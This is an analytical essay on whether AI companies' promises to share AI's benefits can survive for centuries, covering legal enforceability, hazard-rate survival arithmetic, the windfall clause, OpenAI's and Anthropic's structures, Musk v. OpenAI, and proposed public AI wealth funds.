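# Can promises to share the benefits of AI last for centuries?

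## Promises, expropriation and the arithmetic of survival

A benefit-sharing promise is a commitment to pass part of the income, ownership or use of artificial intelligence (AI) to people who would not otherwise receive it. Several AI companies have made such promises, and researchers and international bodies have asked companies and governments for more. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) list what could be shared: the resources for building AI (computing power, data, skilled people), access to finished systems, or money. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that everyone on Earth has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, though they offer no detailed plan for meeting it.

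Any plan to share the benefits of AI has to last. If an AI company promises today to give away a fixed share of its profits, what is the chance that anyone will receive a payment in 2326?

### What a promise can rest on

The company might simply announce that it will give. The Giving Pledge, in which Warren Buffett and Bill Gates ask billionaires to donate at least half their wealth, is a promise of this kind. Park (2015), in *Enforceability of Charitable Pledges*, quotes the campaign's description of the pledge as "a moral commitment to give, not a legal contract."

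Under orthodox common-law doctrine, a court will not enforce a plain promise of a gift, because the recipient gives nothing in return (no "consideration", in legal terms). In *Enforcing Benevolent Promises*, Stoljar gives the example of a rich man who promises money to a passing beggar. The beggar cannot tell whether the man has bound himself or is only guessing that he will still feel generous later, and the more extravagant the promise, the less reason there is to believe it. A promise to give humanity a share of some enormous future fortune closely resembles this case.

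American courts enforce charitable pledges more readily than the doctrine suggests. According to Drennan's *Charitable Pledges*, they almost always do so, even when the charity gave nothing in return and did not substantially rely on the promise. But a charity with a signed pledge form is an identifiable party that can sue for a specific sum, and it is much less clear who would sue on behalf of humanity to enforce a promise to share the benefits of AI.

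A contract normally needs an exchange. Under the Tobacco Master Settlement Agreement of 1998, cigarette manufacturers owe American states annual payments in perpetuity, and in return the states released them from health-related claims, as Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *2026 Tobacco Master Settlement Agreement Forecast* (2026) explains. Most of the people who would gain from an AI company's promise have nothing comparable to trade, so whoever drafts the promise must find consideration elsewhere or choose a legal form that doesn't require it. The effort may be worthwhile. Under a proposed contract called the windfall clause, an AI firm would commit in advance to donate part of any extremely large profits, and Dennis and colleagues think companies may be more likely to honour such promises if they are bound by them from the start.

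Alternatively, the company can hand something over now. Stoljar notes that a completed gift is irrevocable at common law, and a trust can secure future gifts too, even for children not yet born.

The October 2025 reorganisation of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, combined an asset, a contractual right and what reads as a pledge. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation emerged already owning the asset, 26% of the company's shares, worth about $130 billion at the time. It also holds a warrant, a contractual right to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* describes a $25 billion commitment by the Foundation to health research and one other field, which seems to be a pledge about how to use the asset. The Foundation can keep using its shares for the public without further generosity from the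 company, provided it chooses to do so and the shares stay valuable.

### Five ways to fail

Whatever a promise rests on, it can fail in at least five ways.

- Expropriation is the taking of an asset from its owner or beneficiary by a state or other stronger party, without full compensation. Revolutionary movements in Russia and Mexico carried out the first mass expropriations of the twentieth century, according to UNCTAD's *Expropriation* (2012), a handbook from the United Nations' trade and development body.
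- Repudiation is a promisor's refusal to pay what it owes. In a 1989 Massachusetts case, which PastPaperHero's *Congregation Kadimah Toras-Moshe v. DeLeo* summarises for law students, a dead man's estate did not pay his oral pledge to a synagogue, and the court sided with the estate.
- Erosion is the shrinking of what a promise delivers, through inflation or dilution. By 1919 a Nobel Prize was worth 28% of its 1901 value in real terms, as the Nobel Foundation's *Prize amounts 2025* (2026) shows.
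- Purpose drift is the gradual use of an institution's assets for ends its founders did not intend, while the institution survives. American states put only 3.4% of $21.7 billion in tobacco money (taxes as well as settlement payments) into tobacco prevention in fiscal year 2026, The Center Square reported, although the settlement's design was to fund anti-smoking work.
- The promisor can come to an end. Kongo Gumi, a Japanese company that dated from the year 578, went into liquidation in 2006, according to Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015), in *The mortality of companies*.

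The other form of erosion is dilution, which can happen without inflation. If a company with 100 shares issues 100 more to new investors, a foundation that held 26% of the company now holds 13%. The foundation is not necessarily poorer, since the investors' money went into the company, but it loses out if the new shares sold for less than they were worth.

Estimating the risk by counting surviving institutions will miss much of this. Repudiation, erosion and purpose drift all leave an institution standing, often looking healthy from outside, and expropriation can too. UNCTAD distinguishes direct expropriation, where the state takes legal title or physically seizes the property, from indirect expropriation, where the owner keeps the title but loses nearly all the value or control. Indirect expropriation can happen in stages, which lawyers call creeping expropriation. A trust that owned AI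 chips might therefore still be counted as surviving long after a government had decided who could use the chips and at what price.

The legal usage of "expropriation" is also wider than the one above. International law allows a state to expropriate property for a public purpose, without discrimination, with due process and with compensation. If the compensation is full, the beneficiaries are paid what the asset was worth, and the promise may continue in another form. However, an even-handed regulation in the public interest can wipe out much of an asset's value without the state owing anything, and beneficiaries would bear that loss even if a tribunal didn't call it expropriation.

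Erosion makes it hard to say when a promise has failed. If a promise fails once it pays less than half of its original real value, the Nobel Prize failed in 1917, when it stood at 46%. Yet the Nobel Foundation's *Financial management* reports that the prize regained its full original value in 1991, helped by a tax exemption in 1946 and freer investment rules. A simple survival model doesn't allow for such recoveries.

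### Hazard and survival

With some such rule in place, the arithmetic is short. The hazard rate, *h*, is the chance that a promise still in force fails in the coming year. The survival probability, *S(t)*, is the chance that the promise is still in force after *t* years. If the hazard never changes, every year removes the same fraction of whatever chance remains, and

S(t) = exp(−ht),

where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. (Strictly, *h* here is a continuous rate. A rate of 2% gives a 1.98% chance of failure within a year, a difference too small to matter.) The half-life, the time at which the chance of survival reaches one half, is about 0.693 divided by *h*.

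| Hazard rate per year | Still in force after 100 years | Still in force after 300 years | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 74% | about 693 years |
| 0.5% | 61% | 22% | about 139 years |
| 2% | 14% | 0.2% | about 35 years |

So the chance that the company's promise is still in force in 2326 could be three in four or one in four hundred, depending on a yearly risk that sounds small in every row. It would be very hard to tell the rows apart by watching. Over the first ten years the survival probabilities are 99%, 95% and 82%, and someone who followed a single promise for a decade and saw it kept would have learned little about which row it belonged to. (Being in force is also not quite the same as paying. A fixed share of no profit is nothing.)

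Daepp and colleagues studied more than 25,000 publicly traded North American firms between 1950 and 2009, measuring each firm's lifespan from when it first reported sales to when it stopped. A firm's risk of ceasing to report in a given year was roughly constant, whatever its age, and the typical half-life was about ten years. Taking that risk as 10% a year, they extrapolate a chance of about 4.5 in 100,000 that a firm lasts a century. The same formula gives a chance of roughly 1 in 11 trillion that it lasts 300 years.

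I̶t would be a mistake to take that figure seriously.

Another estimate in the same study, which allows for firms still alive when the data end, puts the hazard at 5.8%. That change alone raises the chance of surviving 300 years to about 1 in 36 million. The data span only 60 years, and the extrapolation is hard to reconcile with the firms in Japan and Europe that have lasted for centuries, as the researchers acknowledge.

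The estimate depends even more on what counts as "death". Mergers and acquisitions account for 45% of the exits in the data, and bankruptcies and liquidations for only 8%. A buyer may take on a firm's binding obligations but does not have to adopt the old management's intentions, so a contract could survive a merger that ended a non-binding pledge. If only bankruptcy and liquidation ended the promise, the hazard would be about 0.8% a year and the chance of reaching 2326 about 1 in 11. That is generous, since it treats every other kind of exit as harmless and leaves out expropriation, repudiation, erosion and purpose drift. Depending on the definition of failure, the same dataset gives chances ranging from 1 in 11 trillion to 1 in 11.

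### What a distant payment is worth today

Most economists would value even a guaranteed payment in 2326 less than the same payment now. The discount rate is the yearly rate at which they reduce a future benefit to get its value today. Since 2003 the British Treasury's guidance has set a rate of 3.5% after inflation, according to Oxera's *A formula for success* (2020). At a constant 3.5%, £1 million due in 300 years is worth £1,000,000 × exp(−0.035 × 300), or about £28, today. Oxera's *Social time preference rate for use in long term discounting* (2018) objects that such discounting excludes future generations from today's decisions.

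Now suppose the promise has a hazard of 0.5% a year. Its chance of surviving 300 years is 22%, so the expected value today drops from £28 to about £6. Discounting a risk-free payment at 4% gives the same £6, because exp(−0.035t) × exp(−0.005t) = exp(−0.04t). A constant hazard therefore has the same effect on expected value as an equal increase in the discount rate. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* applies this reasoning to lending, advising creditors to charge interest in line with the yearly chance of default. *Estimating the Philanthropic Discount Rate* includes expropriation and value drift, which is closely related to purpose drift, in the rate a donor should use. Multiplying by the survival probability as well would count the same risk twice.

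The two rates add up neatly but they are different sorts of thing. The choice of discount rate is partly a moral one, about how much weight people in 2326 should get. Someone who gives them exactly the same weight as people alive now, and so refuses to discount their welfare merely for being distant, still has to reckon with the 78% chance that the promise fails before it reaches them. (The neat addition also assumes that the hazard is known, and with an uncertain hazard the sum comes out differently.)

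### Why centuries, and why the first decade

Some promises have no end date. The tobacco companies' payments are perpetual, and ordinary shares like the OpenAI Foundation's do not expire. Estimating what such a promise would be worth in its third century can help show how much of its wording to believe.

Some AI wealth may also arrive late. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) cites slow adoption, the time companies need to reorganise their work, and the "J-curve", in which productivity often dips after a new technology appears and rises only later. The paper places the steep fall in labour's share of income after machines can do every economically valuable task better than people. People who live on wages would most need another source of income then. If that fall came 40 years from now, a promise with a 2% annual hazard would have a 45% chance of still being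 in force when it was first needed.

Many promises will not get that far. OpenAI set up its for-profit arm in 2019 with a cap on investors' returns, and anything above the cap was to go to the nonprofit. By the end of October 2025, OpenAI had replaced that arrangement with ordinary shares. Other pledges may lapse without anyone knowing when. Of the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023, only the one on public reporting let the public check what the companies did, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). Those commitments concerned conduct, not money, but the public would be equally unable to check a profit-sharing pledge without published accounts.

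Early failures matter a lot even in a 300-year forecast. Suppose a promise has a hazard rate of 7% a year for its first decade, while the company is still deciding whether to keep it, and 0.1% a year after that. It has about a 50% chance of surviving the first ten years and, if it does, about a 75% chance of surviving the next 290, so its chance of being in force in 2326 is about 37%.

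## How AI companies have promised to share benefits

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed the most carefully drafted benefit-sharing promise, but no AI company seems to have made it. Companies have made looser promises instead. OpenAI has replaced its profit cap with a shareholding, and Anthropic relies on a trust and on its founders' pledges.

### The windfall clause

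Under the clause, a firm's annual payment depends on its pre-tax profit as a share of gross world product, the total output of every country. This ratio adjusts automatically for growth and inflation, which over three centuries would greatly change the meaning of a threshold fixed in dollars. The payments rise in bands, like income tax. O'Keefe and colleagues illustrate them with a firm that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when they assume gross world product will be $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars).

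| Profit as a share of gross world product | Rate owed on profit in this band | Owed by the example firm |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | Nothing on the first $268 billion |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $24 billion on the next $2.4 trillion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $464 billion on the last $2.3 trillion |
| Above 10% | 50% | Nothing, since its profit stops short of this band |

The total is $488 billion, a little under 10% of the profit. When the proposal appeared, Saudi Aramco was the only company with profits that reached the second band. Apple's 2018 profit was about 0.06% of gross world product.

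The 1% band would raise little money. Its purpose is partly legal, because a firm that has paid small sums for years will find it harder to argue in court that it never meant to be bound. The small payments would also give the recipient practice handling money before the large ones arrive.

That recipient is a separate body, the "distributor", which signs the contract with the firm and passes the money on. The firm owes the money to the distributor, so the distributor could sue for it. The intended beneficiaries would not automatically have that right, although O'Keefe and colleagues suggest letting some or all individuals challenge how the fund is run. Two parties to a contract can normally change it by agreement, so a distributor too friendly with the firm could agree to weaken the firm's obligations.

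O'Keefe and colleagues argue that American law lets company directors promise to give away hundreds of billions of dollars, even though directors have to act in the company's interests, because the windfall is so unlikely. If the firm in the example has a 1% chance of ever owing the $488 billion, signing costs it about $5 billion in expectation, and it gets goodwill from employees, customers and governments in return. But at a 50% chance the expected cost is $244 billion, so the argument weakens as a company becomes more likely to owe the money.

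### Why a firm might sign

In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) found a reason for firms to sign a windfall clause, and it gets stronger as the danger grows. They start from a 2016 model of AI races by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. Each firm has some capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a firm down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the firm with the highest score wins. The winner's *s* is also the chance of avoiding a disaster that would leave every firm with nothing. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity", or how bad a rival's victory seems compared with a disaster.

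Suppose the leading firm is ahead of the runner-up by a capability gap *g*, and everyone knows it. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to *s* − *g* to overtake, and its expected payoff would also be *s* − *g*. If it stays behind, its expected payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is enmity. These payoffs are equal when *s* = *g*/*e*, so that is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.25, and there is a 75% chance of disaster.

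Now suppose all the firms have signed a windfall clause that gives away half the prize, and they regard money going to the chosen causes as only 20% as bad as a disaster. Losing hurts less, because half the prize goes somewhere the loser mostly approves of. Bova and colleagues show that a pledge of share *p*, to causes with enmity *d*, reduces the effective enmity to *e*(1 − *p*)/(1 − *pd*). In this example it falls from 0.8 to about 0.44, and the leader's safety rises from 0.25 to 0.45. Although the leader gives away half the prize, its expected payoff rises from 0.25 to about 0.41, because it is much more likely to have a prize. The runner-up's expected payoff rises from 0.05 to about 0.23.

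A firm would do better still if its rivals signed and it didn't. Bova and colleagues therefore suggest an assurance contract, in which nobody owes anything unless every competitor has signed. Each firm then only has to prefer all of them signing to none signing. Bova and colleagues also found that firms would rarely want to back out after learning who was ahead.

This credibility is fairly narrow, since it covers only the period before anyone has won. Once the disaster has been avoided, the winner in the example gets 1 if it keeps everything and 0.9 if it honours the pledge. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings. They reply that firms have a lot to gain from finding a credible way to commit. That seems right, but it doesn't follow that such a way exists.

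The result also depends on who picks the causes. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, a critique from 2023, predicts that in practice the winning firm's managers would pick them. If so, the benefit in the model disappears, because a winner who can direct the donations loses nothing by making them, and the losers value the winner's chosen causes no more than its profits. The payoffs go back to 1 and 1 − *e*, and safety goes back to 0.25.

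The critique expects a worse outcome, because rival executives probably own some of the winner's shares through ordinary investments, and the clause would reduce what they make from those shares if they lose. The critique suggests that all the firms agree on the same beneficiaries in advance. Having a separate organization distribute the money should also help, although O'Keefe and colleagues are willing to give firms some influence over the spending to win their support.

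### Suing the winner

*England & Wales & Windfalls*, a legal review that its author shelved in 2023, concludes that if a firm signed and then tried to get out of its commitment, English courts would offer the distributor no remedy of much value.

The difficulty is clearest if the firm acts before the windfall arrives, for example by selling its most valuable system to a company that never signed. The distributor could claim damages, but a court would have to value a share of profits that nobody had yet earned. English judges estimate how likely a hypothetical loss is and ignore it if they regard it as remote speculation. Until one firm actually earns more than 1% of the world's output, the idea that it soon will may sound like remote speculation.

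Alternatively, the distributor could ask for specific performance, a court order to carry out the contract. Courts tend to refuse when they think damages would be adequate, as is standard for a promise to pay money. They also refuse if the firm received nothing in return for its promise. The sale itself could rule out this remedy, because courts also refuse if the order would make the firm break a contract with a third party who acted in good faith.

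If a firm owes $488 billion and estimates a 50% chance of losing in court, the expected cost of breaking the contract is $244 billion plus legal fees, compared with $488 billion for honoring it. The firm would have to value its reputation very highly to honor the contract anyway.

The distributor's position looks stronger once the firm has recorded the profit and the payment is due, because the distributor is then claiming a fixed debt and a judge doesn't have to forecast anything. Drafters should probably worry most about the years just before the windfall, when the firm can still move the technology or the profits elsewhere.

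Some contract terms could partly fix these problems. The contract could require the firm to notify the distributor before any important sale, which would leave time to seek an injunction. It could send disputes over damages to a panel of experts, though the firm would push to appoint people who were sceptical about AI. It could also promise shares instead of cash. English courts treat some shares as irreplaceable, so they might be more willing to order a firm to hand them over. The parties could state in the contract that the windfall is not remote speculation, but a court might strike that out as a disguised penalty.

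*England & Wales & Windfalls* also raises a problem for the assurance contract. British competition law forbids "concerted practices" that distort trade, and these can include public announcements that make rivals' behaviour more predictable. If regulators treated industry-wide adoption of the clause as a concerted practice, all the agreements would be void under English law. According to the review, this is unlikely, but companies should avoid the risk by not promoting the clause loudly or urging competitors to join. However, Bova and colleagues' contract requires every competitor to join, and good publicity is one of the main reasons for a company to sign.

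In 2020 the AI alignment researcher Jan Leike raised a more general objection. A firm with $11 trillion in annual profits could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to escape the clause for a single year. The people drafting it, long before anyone knows whether a windfall will come, might have $10 million. Their wording would have to withstand lawyers with a million times their budget. Leike pointed to the "McLibel" case, in which two British campaigners spent about £30,000 defending themselves against McDonald's and lost, though McDonald's allegedly spent only several million, less than a thousand times as much.

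Leike said the numbers were made up, and the $10 trillion is too high for the illustrative schedule. In a world economy of $120 trillion, a firm earning $11 trillion would owe about $2 trillion and would have no reason to spend more than that to avoid paying. The imbalance is still enormous, but it may matter less than it seems because legal spending has diminishing returns. After the first few hundred lawyers, the result depends mostly on the documents and the judge. If one firm earned trillions, governments would probably be richer too, and some might pay for the other side's lawyers.

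Cullen O'Keefe, the proposal's lead author, published the objection and suggested changes to the contract to address it. He suggested naming one recipient, or a few, because millions of separate claimants would struggle to organise a lawsuit. A fee-shifting term would make the firm pay the legal costs of anyone enforcing the clause. Terms borrowed from loan agreements could require the firm to keep proper accounts, compensate the recipient for losses and stay in an agreed jurisdiction.

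O'Keefe's preferred version would turn the right to payment into a security that investors can trade. Owners of the security would have their own money at stake and could afford to sue. But the payments would go to them rather than to the public. The public would get its money early, from the sale of the security, and the price would be lower the more buyers doubted that the firm would pay.

These terms would make the clause harder to evade in court, but they would do less to restrain a firm powerful enough to ignore a court. None of them has been tested in practice. In 2023, *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* reported that no firm was known to have set up a legally binding trust under such a clause.

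### OpenAI's profit cap and what replaced it

OpenAI built a limit on investors' profits into its structure. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory with a mission to develop AI safely and for the benefit of all humanity, and later added a for-profit subsidiary to pay for training its models. According to *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* (Murray and Andhov, 2026), investors in the subsidiary could receive at most 100 times what they put in. Someone who invested $10 million could take out up to $1 billion, and the nonprofit would get anything above that.

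The nonprofit's 26% shareholding, which replaced the cap in October 2025, gives it more than the cap would have if the company's returns are ordinary, but less if they are extremely large. The cap was meant for those extreme cases. For example, if the caps on all the investors added up to $1 trillion and the company eventually returned $1 trillion in total, the nonprofit would get nothing under the cap and $260 billion from a 26% stake. If the company returned $5 trillion, the nonprofit would get $4 trillion under the cap and $1.3 trillion from the stake. It would get the same amount either way if total returns were about $1.35 trillion. These figures leave out the Foundation's warrant, which would narrow the gap when returns are very large.

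The nonprofit formally controlled the subsidiary and was also owed its excess profits, so the nonprofit's consent to such a change counted as the beneficiary's consent. The rest of humanity had no vote. The nonprofit's control was not very secure either. Its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Within five days, under pressure from employees and from Microsoft, the largest outside investor, Altman was back and a new board was taking over.

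The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, provided the outside check on the conversion. State attorneys general are the officials mainly responsible for making American charities keep to their purposes. The two offices negotiated with OpenAI for about a year and let the conversion proceed on conditions. The Foundation kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors, and its safety committee kept its authority over the company's models. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must put the mission ahead of shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI also said that within a year a second Foundation director would give up a vote on the company's board and become an observer. These conditions are much more about control and safety than about how much money the public gets.

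*OpenAI completed restructuring, freeing it to go public* notes that investors can now earn unlimited returns. The company can also issue new shares to raise money, and as expected, this has diluted the Foundation's stake, from 26% to about 22.5%. So far the dilution has not reduced the stake's value. At the $852 billion valuation reported in May 2026, a 22.5% stake would be worth about $192 billion, well above the original $130 billion.

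Most of that wealth is on paper. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* describes a $40.5 million round of grants, a small start on a $25 billion commitment. It also quotes Orson Aguilar, who leads a coalition of critics, asking whether the Foundation is "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". An ordinary citizen who suspected that the Foundation was under Altman's control could complain to an attorney general, but would probably have no right to sue.

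### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk had a better claim to be heard than most people because he co-founded OpenAI and put $38 million into it in its early years. He sued in 2024, accusing his co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves. OpenAI replied that nobody had promised it would stay a nonprofit forever, that Musk knew this, and that he had wanted sole control.

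Before the trial, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to throw out the charitable-trust claim, although she found the evidence unclear, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. A jury in Oakland, California, then heard three weeks of testimony. On 18 May 2026 it took two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. The time limit was three years, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The jury's finding was only advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the claims the same day, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

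The court never decided whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust. The verdict form covered only timing, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026).

Musk announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, but it looks difficult. In Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*, the law professor Shubha Ghosh says that appeals on this point are very rare because the rule is usually clear. Murray and Andhov expect the court to consider only a narrow legal question, such as when a reasonable plaintiff should have realised that OpenAI had changed. Even if Musk wins on that, the question of the trust would probably still need its own trial.

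A three-year limit works badly when an organization drifts from its purpose gradually, though it is reasonable for a dispute between people who know each other and can watch what the other side is doing. OpenAI created a subsidiary with capped returns and partly withheld a model in 2019, sold a product whose workings it kept secret in 2020, and removed the cap on returns in 2025. A court may tell someone who sues at the first step that no harm has happened yet, and someone who waits until the pattern is obvious that it is too late. If a promise is meant to last for centuries, many of its beneficiaries won't have been born when the three years begin. Murray and Andhov think the case shows how hard it is to rely on private individuals to hold nonprofits to their purposes. That leaves enforcement to the attorneys general, who in this case had already chosen to negotiate.

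### Anthropic's trust and its founders' pledges

Anthropic's main safeguard is the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Under the structure in Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public, the trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold the company's stock. The trust's power has no end date, but it can change. In the original design, published in 2023, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could alter the trust without the trustees' agreement.

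The trust doesn't owe anyone a payment, and the directors it appoints may or may not want to share the company's wealth. Separately, the seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. They can do this without losing control of the company, because they jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything outside the trust's powers. Unless a founder has signed a pledge to a particular charity or already handed over the shares, it is hard to see who could sue if the founder never gave. In that respect the pledges resemble the Giving Pledge.

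Anthropic has already withdrawn one well-known promise, though it concerned safety, not money. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind. It argued that a developer who stops alone while less careful rivals continue may leave the world less safe. Critics replied that the company was warning about dangerous AI while racing to build it first, and a public statement organised by the Center for AI Safety in November 2026 criticised the decision. Anthropic had written the commitment itself and could change it without anyone else's consent. A company that wanted to stop giving away its profits could likewise argue that keeping its promise alone would hand the lead to competitors.

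### How companies treated their White House commitments

Individual cases like these can mislead, so a count would be better. The nearest thing to one is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, which scored 16 companies on the eight commitments that the Biden administration obtained from 2023 onwards. Most of the commitments were about safety and security. The eighth comes closest to benefit-sharing, since it includes research on problems such as climate change and cancer, and support for training students and workers.

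The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the original text. They searched what every company had published up to the end of 2024 and made 480 judgements. A company scored a point if its own documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained AI system, averaging 17%, with 11 companies scoring zero.

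These figures partly measure how much companies publish. A company that kept its promise but published no evidence got the same zero as one that did nothing, and there are decent reasons not to publish details about security. Apple had also signed only in July 2024, so it had less than six months to produce any evidence. The figures could also overstate the effect of the promises, because a company could score a point for something it would have done anyway. For both reasons, 53% is weak evidence about the yearly risk that a promise fails.

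The spread of scores is probably more informative than the average. All 16 companies made broadly the same promises to the same government, with no penalty for ignoring them, yet their scores ranged from 13% to 83%. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Companies that signed earlier also tended to do better, but the scores don't show whether they were more committed or just larger, more closely watched and better at paperwork.

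The study partly blames the commitments themselves, which were often too vague to tell what would count as keeping them and had no monitoring system. It recommends precise wording and a public report, six months after signing, on what each company has done. A promise about money should be easier to check than most of these if it names an amount, a date and a recipient. The windfall clause has all three, at least on paper. The OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion commitment has an amount and two broad fields of work.

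## Public wealth funds and shared computing power

Governments can also own AI wealth on their citizens' behalf. A public wealth fund is a state-owned pool of assets whose returns go to citizens or public services. Senator Bernie Sanders and OpenAI each proposed one for AI in 2026. Nobody has tried this with AI companies, but governments have run similar funds on oil and phosphate money for decades, with very mixed results.

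### How a public wealth fund works

The Norwegian parliament created its oil fund by statute in 1990, and the state made the first deposit in 1996. The state pays in all its net income from oil and gas. The Ministry of Finance owns the fund on the public's behalf, and the central bank invests it entirely outside Norway. Each year parliament decides how much to move into the ordinary budget, so Norwegians get public services rather than cheques. A guideline from 2001 limits the average withdrawal to the fund's expected real return, which the government first estimated at 4% and lowered to 3% in 2017. A simple majority in parliament could drop the guideline or amend the statute.

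A 1976 amendment to Alaska's constitution requires at least a quarter of the state's oil royalties to go into the Alaska Permanent Fund and bars the legislature from spending the principal. Changing those rules would take a two-thirds vote in each house and then a majority of voters. But the yearly dividend to residents, which the fund is famous for, depends on an ordinary law.

A public wealth fund has to take in money, manage it, and pay it out to the right people. A fund that is secure at one of these stages can still be vulnerable at another.

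### Sanders's bill: half the stock

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate, a bill to put half of every large American AI company into a public fund. It would apply to companies with more than $200 million in annual receipts from AI services, data centres, AI hardware or advanced robotics. Companies that also do other business would have to split off the AI part. Each AI company would pay a one-time tax in newly issued shares. According to American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?*, a company with 100 shares would have to create 100 more and give them all to the Treasury, rather than hand over 50 existing shares.

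To protect the fund from dilution, a company that later issued shares to investors or employees would also have to issue the same number to the fund. This would make raising money expensive. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion after the tax, so its private owners hold $50 billion, and it raises $10 billion from new investors. The company is now worth $110 billion, and the fund's half is worth $55 billion. The new investors will insist on shares worth $10 billion, which leaves the old owners with $45 billion. The old owners have in effect given the fund half of the money raised, so companies would probably borrow instead wherever they could.

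The Treasury would hold the shares, and a commission of seven would vote them and choose directors. The president would appoint the commissioners, with the Senate's consent, from lists supplied by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House. No more than four could belong to one party, and the president could remove them only for cause. (The Trump administration has argued in court that similar limits on removal are unconstitutional.)

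Congress could spend up to 5% of the fund's average market value each year on direct payments and on services such as health care and housing. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* puts the first payment at over $1,000 a person. That matches 5% of $7 trillion, or $350 billion, divided among the roughly 340 million people in the United States.

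It is less clear that the fund would have the cash. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that the fund could not sell its shares and would have to rely on dividends, and that Sanders acknowledged many AI firms are unprofitable. Companies generally pay dividends on all their shares, so they would have to pay out about $700 billion in total for the fund to receive $350 billion. S&P 500 companies together paid roughly $630 billion in dividends in 2024. If the fund's shares yielded 1% a year, each person would get about $200.

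Sanders's office also states that if the companies fell in value, the companies, not the government, would bear the losses. That seems wrong, because the owner of half a company bears half of any fall in its value, even if the government would not have to put in more money. A fund that can't sell its shares also can't reduce that risk. Norway, by contrast, spread its risk by turning income from one volatile commodity into small stakes in thousands of foreign companies.

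Sanders argues in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that AI is built on humanity's collective knowledge, so its wealth should benefit humanity. Unlike a tax on profits, which would only raise money, the bill's voting shares would also let the commission block decisions that it thought would harm the public, such as ones likely to cause widespread job losses.

American Action Forum, a think tank that favours free markets, objects mainly to those votes. The commission's directors could put worker welfare or environmental goals ahead of a company's finances, and shareholders couldn't sue them for it. The commission would also have directors on the boards of rival companies. The bill forbids the commission to coordinate these companies' behaviour, but American Action Forum doubts anyone could enforce this when all the directors have the same goals. The fund's two purposes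 also conflict, since a commission that slowed a company to protect jobs would probably reduce the dividend.

The Center Square quotes critics who expect AI companies to move abroad. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* summary describes rules that would still tax a company that left if its managers stayed in the United States or most of its shareholders were the same. Those rules would do little about founders who started their next company in another country.

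The bill went to the Senate Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it, and BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) records no later action. Roll Call described it as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. It will lapse in early January 2027, when the current Congress ends, unless both houses pass it first.

### OpenAI's offer: 1 to 5%

OpenAI has offered much less, but voluntarily. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*, which relies on Financial Times reporting, the company proposed donating 1% to 5% of its equity to start a public wealth fund. Altman and White House officials had discussed a government stake for more than a year. As of July 2026 they had not agreed on final terms, and Anthropic was reportedly not in the talks.

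NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026) values the stake at $42.6 billion and reports that executives suggested the Alaska fund as a model. The stake is worth about $125 per American, so a fund that paid out 5% a year would send each person about $6. Other leading AI companies would also give 5% under the proposal, though it was unclear whether they supported the idea. If they were the companies Sanders has in mind, the yearly payment would be about $100 per person.

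Altman proposed something far larger in a 2021 essay, *Moore's Law for Everything*. Big companies would pay a tax of 2.5% of their market value every year, payable in shares, and the proceeds would go to all adult citizens. If citizens kept the shares, they would own half of each company after about 27 years, so the proposal differs from Sanders's bill mostly in speed.

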